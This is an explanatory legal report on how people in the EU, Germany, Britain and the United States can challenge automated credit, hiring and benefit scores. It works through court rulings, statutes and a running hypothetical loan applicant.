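Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a free copy of the personal data the bank holds about her. The bank must also tell her where it got the data and who has received them. It has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. She doesn't have to say why she wants the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided this in 2023 in the case of a patient who wanted dental records for a claim against the dentist. She can therefore use an Article 15 request to get some of the information that discovery would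 provide, before anyone has sued.

Her copy should show the debt-to-income ratio of 35% and the car loan she has paid off. Article 16 entitles her to have the entry corrected. If a credit bureau supplied it, she can make the same requests to the bureau. The German government set out these rights in a reply to members of parliament, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026). It said that bureaus must respond to a request for correction or deletion within one month, and that the data protection authorities of the German states enforce the rules. The government said it had no information on how many of the bureaus' entries are wrong.

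Correcting the entry does not reopen the refusal, because Article 16 covers data, not decisions based on them. To find out whether the 35% led to the refusal, she needs to know how the bank turned her data into a score. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), regards it as settled that this right applies only if there was an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22. How much she can learn about the model therefore depends on what counts as such a decision.

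### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

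Article 22 plainly applies if the bank's software refused the applicant at 0.73 and nobody at the bank looked at her application. But many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, so for years rejected customers had nobody to ask. Hubrig (2026) describes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* how banks sent people to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

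In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in Case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding*, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

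Their reasoning was largely practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people could ask only the lender about the logic behind it. The lender usually doesn't know how the bureau calculates its scores, and the bureau, which does, wouldn't have to explain them to the people it scored.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. A bank whose officers approve a third of the applicants with low scores would be harder to classify. The judgment also concerns a score that one company produces and another uses, but the applicant's bank both produced and used hers. If a loan officer looked at her score of 0.73 before refusing her, she would have to argue that the officer contributed too little to count, and the judgment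 would help her only by analogy.

### How much the company has to explain

Once there is an automated decision, the next dispute is usually about what "meaningful information" means. The Court of Justice answered this in February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had used an automated assessment and found the customer not creditworthy enough.

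The judges held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so how much it helps the loan applicant would again depend on whether the bank mentions the 35% it recorded.

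The judges also said that people need the information to use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest a decision. An explanation too vague to support an objection therefore falls short of the legal standard, even if it is accurate.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that national law cannot impose such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may still withhold the formula, but the company can no longer make that decision by itself.

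### Four cases against SCHUFA

German courts used to give companies much more protection. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held under an earlier law that the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups were trade secrets, and that secrecy outweighed the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

The same court returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four cases with almost identical reasoning. Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the letters listed the person's stored data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data, including past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. The claimants wanted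 to know how SCHUFA had combined these types of data. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. It held that SCHUFA has to explain a score only if the score was decisive for a decision with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract. The judges in Dresden now have to check this for each score.

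The judges' reasoning is less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. A claim about a particular part of the formula could presumably still go before a judge under the procedure from the Austrian case. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the 2023 letters would not be enough if the duty to explain applies, but that the Dresden court must decide how detailed the explanation has to be. The claimants must also rewrite the parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

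The Federal Court of Justice's ruling is most useful to other people because it makes the customer's burden of proof much lighter. A rejected customer cannot see how the lender reached its decision, yet the OLG Nürnberg (2025), another higher regional court, had placed the burden of proving an automated decision on her. It did not require the bureau to help, because the bureau cannot see into the lender's process either. The Federal Court of Justice left the burden with the customer, but if SCHUFA sends a bank her score on Monday and the bank refuses her on Wednesday, the courts will presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA would then probably need evidence from the bank to show otherwise, so its ignorance of the bank's process now counts against it. Rijo notes that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much from consumers.

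Hubrig welcomes this presumption but calls the judgments a dangerous turn overall, because people can inspect the weights only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, the right of access should let citizens examine a scoring system before it excludes them. The objection is serious for someone who suspects a fault and wants to deal with it before applying for a mortgage. The judges even questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. But for someone a bank has already refused, the easier proof is probably worth more than a general right to inspect the weights.

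### Germany's new scoring law

Part of that objection may be out of date, because a new German law took effect on 20 November 2026. Parliament passed it in April as part of a larger act on consumer credit, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Germany needed a new rule because a credit bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it depends on a law that authorises automated decisions. The referring judges in the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that the old provision was good enough.

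The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act allows scoring under conditions. Whoever creates a score about someone's future behaviour, for use in deciding on a contract with her, must tell her on request:

- which of her data and which criteria went into it;
- how the criteria with the most influence were weighted against each other;
- how much the particular score can be relied on to show;
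- what scores exist and who received them.

Nothing in this list requires her to have suffered a disadvantage first. She could ask about the weights before she applies for a loan, which the October judgments would not have allowed her to do under the GDPR.

Section 37a also bans certain data from scores, including a person's age, sex, name and address, anything from her use of social networks, and information about payments into and out of her bank account. In 2023, SCHUFA's data included dates of birth and gender. The ban could give the applicant a new objection. Her bank calculated her score of 0.73 partly from her bank account, and if it used her incoming and outgoing payments, the score would be unlawful even if it was accurate. Whoever uses a score must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the permitted data are relevant to the behaviour the score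 predicts.

Bureaus also face limits on which unpaid debts they may count. If no court has confirmed a debt and the debtor has not acknowledged it, a bureau may generally count it only if she has not disputed it and has received two written reminders and a warning that a bureau may take it into account. A separate rule applies if the arrears would justify ending the contract without notice. These limits wouldn't help with the car loan, because the bank counted it as a current debt, not an overdue one.

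The act goes further for ordinary consumer loans. According to the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), a borrower can demand human intervention whenever the credit check includes automated processing, even if the check isn't solely automated. She can then get a clear explanation of the check and of the part that automated processing played in the decision, put her own view, and have the lender review both the check and the refusal. These rights don't cover mortgages. They come from an EU directive on consumer credit, so other member states have to introduce equivalent ones.

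Banks also have to change their refusal letters. If a bank refuses a loan because of information from a credit bureau, it must immediately tell the applicant what the bureau reported, which database it consulted and what categories of data it considered. If the false entry for the car loan came from a bureau, she would see it without asking. If the entry was in the bank's own records, the bank would have to tell her that it had used automated processing and how to contest the decision, but she might still need Article 15 to find the 35%.

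The law also requires those who create scores to keep the information needed for these answers, but only for one year. The people who sued SCHUFA over their 2023 letters were still waiting for a final answer at the end of 2026, so an applicant would be wise to ask for everything early.

### Complaining to a regulator

A complaint to a data protection authority is free. The authority can demand documents that the applicant could not get herself, order an organisation to comply with the law, and fine it. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can go to court, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that judges must then review the authority's decision in full.

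The largest case on automated decisions shows that this route can be powerful but slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

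The authority found that these were fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits. It also found that Uber had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. No court has yet given a final ruling.

The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited about eight years for the authority's decision. A fine does not compensate them or establish that any particular driver was innocent of fraud or deserved better ratings, because the authority could find Uber's way of making decisions unlawful without finding the decisions wrong. This helps drivers whose case is weak on the facts, but a driver who wants the accusation of fraud withdrawn needs a further finding.

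### Going to court

The applicant can also sue the bank or the bureau for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if a breach of the regulation has harmed her. The harm need not be financial or serious, but she has to prove that it occurred and that the breach caused it. For the car loan, she has to show that the bank would have approved her with the correct ratio, which again requires rerunning the model.

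A challenge to automated scoring as a whole is unlikely to succeed. Munich's higher regional court (OLG München, 2025) held that such scoring is not unlawful in itself, because credit bureaus and lenders normally have a legitimate interest in it. A person who wants a court to stop the scoring must identify a specific fault in how her own data was handled.

Even if a rejected loan applicant wins her case, the judge will probably not order the bank to lend. The German government stresses that companies are in principle free to choose their contract partners. She can realistically hope for corrected data, an explanation, a new decision and perhaps compensation.

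### The AI Act and the plans for Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for judging people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

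Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even if a bank officer signs each refusal, because it does not require that software made the decision alone. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a review, and only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The decision must also involve an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a points table that the bank's staff drew up by hand would probably fall outside the article.

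Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposed delay covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. This delay would let a bank argue that nobody can use the right under Article 86 until the definition applies.

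The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, a point lawyers have long disputed. People would keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Another change would let organisations refuse a request for data if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This should not affect a loan applicant who wants to correct a false debt, but a bank might try to use it against someone who openly wants their file as evidence for a lawsuit.

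### Britain's new rules

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A British bank previously needed one of the three exceptions to refuse people automatically. It can now do so without any of them if it has safeguards in place.

Under Article 22A, these rules cover decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

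Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. A bank may not use software alone to make a significant decision based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D lets the government use regulations to add to these safeguards and to decide whether certain kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, a question left mainly to judges in the EU.

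If the applicant lived in Britain and no officer had looked at her file, she would have much the same rights against the bank as under the GDPR, but her rights against a credit bureau would be less certain. British courts may take account of rulings the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, but they don't have to follow them, so it is unsettled whether a bureau's score can itself be a decision in Britain.

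She could also take her complaint elsewhere. Since June 2026 British organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. If the dispute is with a lender, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides according to what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. An ombudsman can consider the fact that she had paid off the car loan, whether or not the decision was solely automated, but is likely to leave the choice of 0.80 as the threshold to the bank's commercial judgement.

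### A signature can remove the right

Much still depends on whether a person took part in the decision.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can she have the decision reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, including a bureau's score on which a lender draws strongly | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Germany, consumer loans | A credit check that includes automated processing | Yes |
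| Germany, section 37a | A decision based on a probability score | Yes, by a person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system | No |
| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes |

Article 22 and the British rules do not apply if an officer considers the applicant's file properly, even if the officer still relies on the false 35%. She can correct the entry, but these rules then give her no right to contest the refusal. They should still apply if the officer merely clicks "confirm". In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's deactivations of drivers had been little more than symbolic. But the applicant would have to find out what the officer did. If officers confirmed 997 of the last 1,000 refusals that the software recommended, this would be good evidence that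 they add nothing, but she can't get these figures by requesting her own data, because they concern other people.

The German rules on consumer loans avoid this problem because they cover any automated processing in the credit check. They suit credit decisions better than Article 22 does, but they don't help a job applicant or someone who has lost a benefit.

### Faults that affect a group

Germany's new credit act forbids lenders to set worse conditions for a loan because of a consumer's nationality, residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin or age. To prove that a lender did this, the applicant would normally need figures on many other people. The list does not include a short credit history, which her bank's model may underrate, although short histories may be more common among people who are young or have recently moved to the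 country.

Organisations can sometimes act where individuals can't. The French drivers complained together, and German consumer associations can now go to court to stop breaches of the scoring rules, because the Bundesgesetzblatt text adds section 37a to the laws they may enforce this way. An association could challenge a bureau's use of people's addresses without finding a customer who could prove that she was refused a loan because of it. A model that uses only permitted data but scores one group inaccurately would be harder to challenge, since the association would have to show that the data were not relevant or that the lender discriminated unlawfully.

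### When does a challenge succeed?

The law provides a test for some objections, such as whether an entry is accurate or whether a score uses someone's bank payments, but not for the right to contest a decision. Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement specifies what the applicant must prove or when the bank must change its decision. The German act requires the lender to review the refusal but lists no grounds for reversing it. The Bundesgesetzblatt text adds fines for lenders that fail to tell borrowers about their rights, but none for lenders that carry out the review badly.

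The definitions of Freiesleben and colleagues could fill part of this gap. If rerunning the score with the correct ratio puts the applicant above the bank's threshold, a reviewer who still refuses her should have to give a new reason. A court might well infer this requirement from the purpose of Article 22, but legislators could have stated it explicitly.

That would not help with a complaint about the threshold itself. Even if the applicant had good figures showing that 0.80 was the wrong threshold, the reviewer could listen, confirm that it is the bank's policy, and refuse her again.

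## How can a score be challenged under United States law?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. No federal law gives people a general right to have an automated decision explained, reviewed or reversed, so a person's options depend on who made the decision and what it was about. The Constitution binds public bodies such as schools and benefit agencies. Separate laws cover credit, consumer reports and discrimination, and a few states are adding general rules on automated decisions.

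### Due process against public bodies

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, no state may take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A disability benefit counts as property once someone is entitled to it, and so does a teaching job under a contract that protects against arbitrary dismissal. A first-time applicant for the job usually has no property to lose, and the amendment does not apply to a private bank.

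Courts decide how much process a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Opacity mainly affects the risk of a mistake, because a hearing will correct few errors if nobody there can find them.

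In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas considered EVAAS, the value-added model that Houston's school district used when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The teachers could see their scores and a general description of the method, but not the software, which SAS kept as a trade secret, or all the data on other teachers' pupils that went into the calculation. Their union argued that they had no way to check a score that could lead to their dismissal.

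The district admitted that it did not verify the scores either. An expert for the union saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The model also estimates all teachers' effects together, so a mistake about one teacher can change the scores of others. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score after the analysis was finished without recalculating everyone's.

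The judge allowed this claim to go to trial. He added that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions and leave the trade secret intact. But he rejected a separate claim that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use crude measures. The teachers won a settlement because they could not check the calculation, and nobody had to decide whether any score was wrong. The district paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot verify.

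In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS ratings that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the ratings, his own answers and his criminal record, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighted this information to produce the ratings. He argued that the secrecy denied him a sentence based on accurate information, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account.

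He lost on all three points. The court reasoned that he could check his answers and record for mistakes, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But it ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report that includes a score must also warn in writing that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority defendants too high. A judge cannot tell from these general warnings whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

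Stewart presents the case as failing for lack of evidence and quotes the court as calling the opacity of COMPAS "a significant problem". The phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, describing the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS. Lawyers on both sides had struggled to explain the tool at the hearing, and the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The majority's reasoning is less favorable to defendants than Stewart's account suggests, because the majority treated access to the inputs as enough.

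The Texas judge wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation itself. The score also mattered more in Houston, where it could be the reason for a dismissal, while the Wisconsin judge could point to Loomis's record and the circumstances of his offence. An agency that wants to shield a score from challenge therefore has a reason to call it one factor among several, even if its officials rely on it heavily.

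People who lost disability benefits have had more success. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of the budgets fell sharply. The state sent recipients letters with the new amounts but no adequate explanation, and at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the recipients argued that the letters and the formula violated due process. After a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, the recipients' experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible before building the formula. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and the state later agreed in a settlement to replace it.

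Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a long assessment, and some people with severe disabilities lost more than 40% of their hours. They could see the assessment and the new total, but not how one led to the other. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not explain the cuts well enough. In a state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, recipients argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice, and in 2018 a judge barred its use for that reason.

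The Arkansas lawsuits also uncovered mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. The state judge's ruling did not depend on those mistakes, so the department could still adopt a different algorithm if it followed the right procedure, and it later adopted one. Idaho's recipients won a ruling against the formula itself, but only after their experts had examined it. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the Idaho recipients, and a legal aid organisation represented those in Arkansas. Few people who lose hours of care could pay for such a case themselves.

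### What the bank must tell a refused borrower

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused loan applicant to the lender's reasons, although a private lender does not owe her a hearing. The lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, the notice, called an *adverse action notice*, must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

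The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a score. In one, the lender compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose the bank does this for the applicant:

| Factor | The bank's file on her | Average for people who just pass | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 35% | 25% | −0.075 |
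| Length of credit history | 2 years | 6 years | −0.040 |
| Late payments | None | One | +0.030 |
| Everything else | – | – | +0.015 |

The effects add up to −0.07, the gap between 0.80 and 0.73. The bank reports the two factors that lowered her score, so her letter lists a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history. With her true ratio of 20%, the first effect would be about +0.04 and her score would be 0.84.

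Her letter describes the calculation accurately, but it can leave out every number in the table. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the bank need not tell her what it counts as repayment or why it chose 0.80. She would learn which factors to ask about, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives her no right to an answer.

### Does the guidance on complex algorithms still stand?

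The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, used to tell lenders how these duties apply to machine learning. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the bureau required lenders to give precise reasons even when their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. CFPB (2023) said lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on the official sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect why they refused someone.

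The bureau has since withdrawn this guidance. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the withdrawal covered several documents on adverse action notices and complex models. The bureau left open the possibility of reissuing some of them.

Lenders' duty to give reasons has not changed, because it comes from the act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models. A borrower can still sue over vague or inaccurate reasons, and a judge may find the old circulars persuasive. But she can no longer cite them as the regulator's current view, and the regulator seems less likely to take up her complaint. According to WBK, the bureau also withdrew guidance on how companies must investigate disputed credit entries, and a 2012 bulletin that accepted disparate impact as a basis for claims under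 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Correcting a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant stronger rights, but only over data from a *consumer reporting agency*, such as a credit bureau. If the bank refused her partly because of a bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. If it used a credit score, it must give her the score and the main factors behind it. The bank must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

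If the report still lists the car loan, she could send the bureau proof that she has paid it off. The bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and pass the dispute on to the car lender, which must also investigate. If the entry is wrong or the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. She therefore doesn't have to prove the error beyond doubt, which helps her if the car lender does not reply.

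The act does not require the bank to reconsider its refusal. She would have to apply again, and by then the bank might have a new model or threshold. She would be worse off if the false entry were in the bank's own records, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act, unlike Article 15 of the GDPR in Europe, would not entitle her to a copy of the bank's file.

A score can also be wrong even when every entry in the report is accurate. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay $100 million because a coding error caused it to send lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022. A borrower who checked her report during those weeks might have found nothing to dispute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also excludes risk scores from the general right to see one's file and has separate, narrower rules on disclosing credit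 scores.

People who sue over an error must also show that it did them concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them sue over the inaccuracy, because the bureau had sent their reports to other companies. The loan applicant could meet this requirement more easily, since the bank received the false entry and refused her.

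### Suing the company that made the software

No general federal law requires an employer to tell rejected candidates why it turned them down. A candidate who suspects the software was at fault usually has to rely on discrimination law. The most important case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software (HR Dive, 2026). He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages people who are Black, female, disabled or over 40.

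The plaintiffs suing Workday rely mainly on disparate impact, meaning a much lower selection rate for a protected group. They therefore do not have to prove that Workday intended to discriminate or that any particular score was inaccurate. In age cases, Workday can defend itself by showing that a reasonable factor other than age caused the difference. It does not have to prove business necessity.

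The plaintiffs have won most of the legal arguments so far. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let them sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, although two federal appeals courts have held that it does not. That July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

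In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. She let the plaintiffs pursue a further claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes this as a refusal to dismiss the claim, which may make the victory sound larger than it was. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Workday had objected only to the plaintiffs adding the theory at that stage and had not challenged the sufficiency of their allegations.

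The dispute is now about evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but to belong to the group, each must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence this happened to the overwhelming majority of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

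- Employers choose whether to switch on the features, and their own staff decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. If employers rejected 95% of older applicants with the software and 85% without it, people in both groups would report rejections even though the software could be doing harm. Comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants would be a better test, but the plaintiffs cannot do that without the missing data on age, which is a serious problem for them. An individual also has no obvious way to tell whether an employer had switched a feature on. Lin will hear Workday's request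 on 9 March 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants.

The plaintiffs also have to pay to gather evidence. In January 2026, Lin (2026) questioned whether their lawyers intended to commit the resources needed to complete discovery. In May, another judge ruled that Workday may be able to withhold bias tests it ran at its lawyers' direction, though not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), this gives employers some protection. Applicants may have to repeat analysis that Workday has already done.

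A few states now require employers to disclose more. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants about it, and from October 2027, Connecticut will require some notices to name the software. Such notices would help future applicants show that an employer used a tool, but not what score it gave them.

### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

In another lawsuit, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik seek to give job applicants the rights that borrowers already have. They argue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* that the hiring company Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that Eightfold secretly compiles dossiers on applicants and rates their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action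 Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that an agency supplies for hiring decisions as well as for credit, including reports on a person's character or general reputation. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. If Eightfold's ratings count as consumer reports, an applicant could find that her dossier omits her last job and correct it before the employer decides. She would not have to belong to a protected group or prove that the software is biased.

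Her options for challenging the rating itself are less clear. If her dossier is correct but Eightfold rates her 2 out of 5, she would have to argue that a prediction can be inaccurate under the act. The lawsuit is therefore more likely to help people whose dossiers contain false data than people whom the model rates wrongly from correct data.

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold denies scraping social media. The plaintiffs could once have relied on a 2024 statement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover algorithmic hiring scores, but the bureau withdrew that statement too in May 2025. The case has moved from a California state court to a federal court, which does not appear to have decided yet whether the ratings are consumer reports.

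### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology, explain an adverse outcome in plain language, let them correct their personal data, and offer meaningful human review. It must also keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*.

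Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that an adverse outcome can be reduced access to a service or a materially worse price or other term. A loan approved at an unusually high interest rate might therefore qualify. But according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the old law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law gives individuals a procedure for objecting but requires less of organisations that could look for faults across thousands of decisions.

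The starting date could still change. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January, and the public could comment on a draft until 26 October. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old law in April and can ask a federal court to block the new one once the rules are final.

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. A business must notify people before using the technology. On request, it must tell a person why it used the technology, how the technology's logic worked in her case and what the outcome was, though it may leave out trade secrets. She can also opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority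 to overturn the decision.

These rights have large gaps. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having a person who understands the output properly consider it and make the decision. In hiring, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well candidates would do the job, and the tool works as intended without unlawfully discriminating. A rejected candidate would struggle to find out whether the business meets these conditions.

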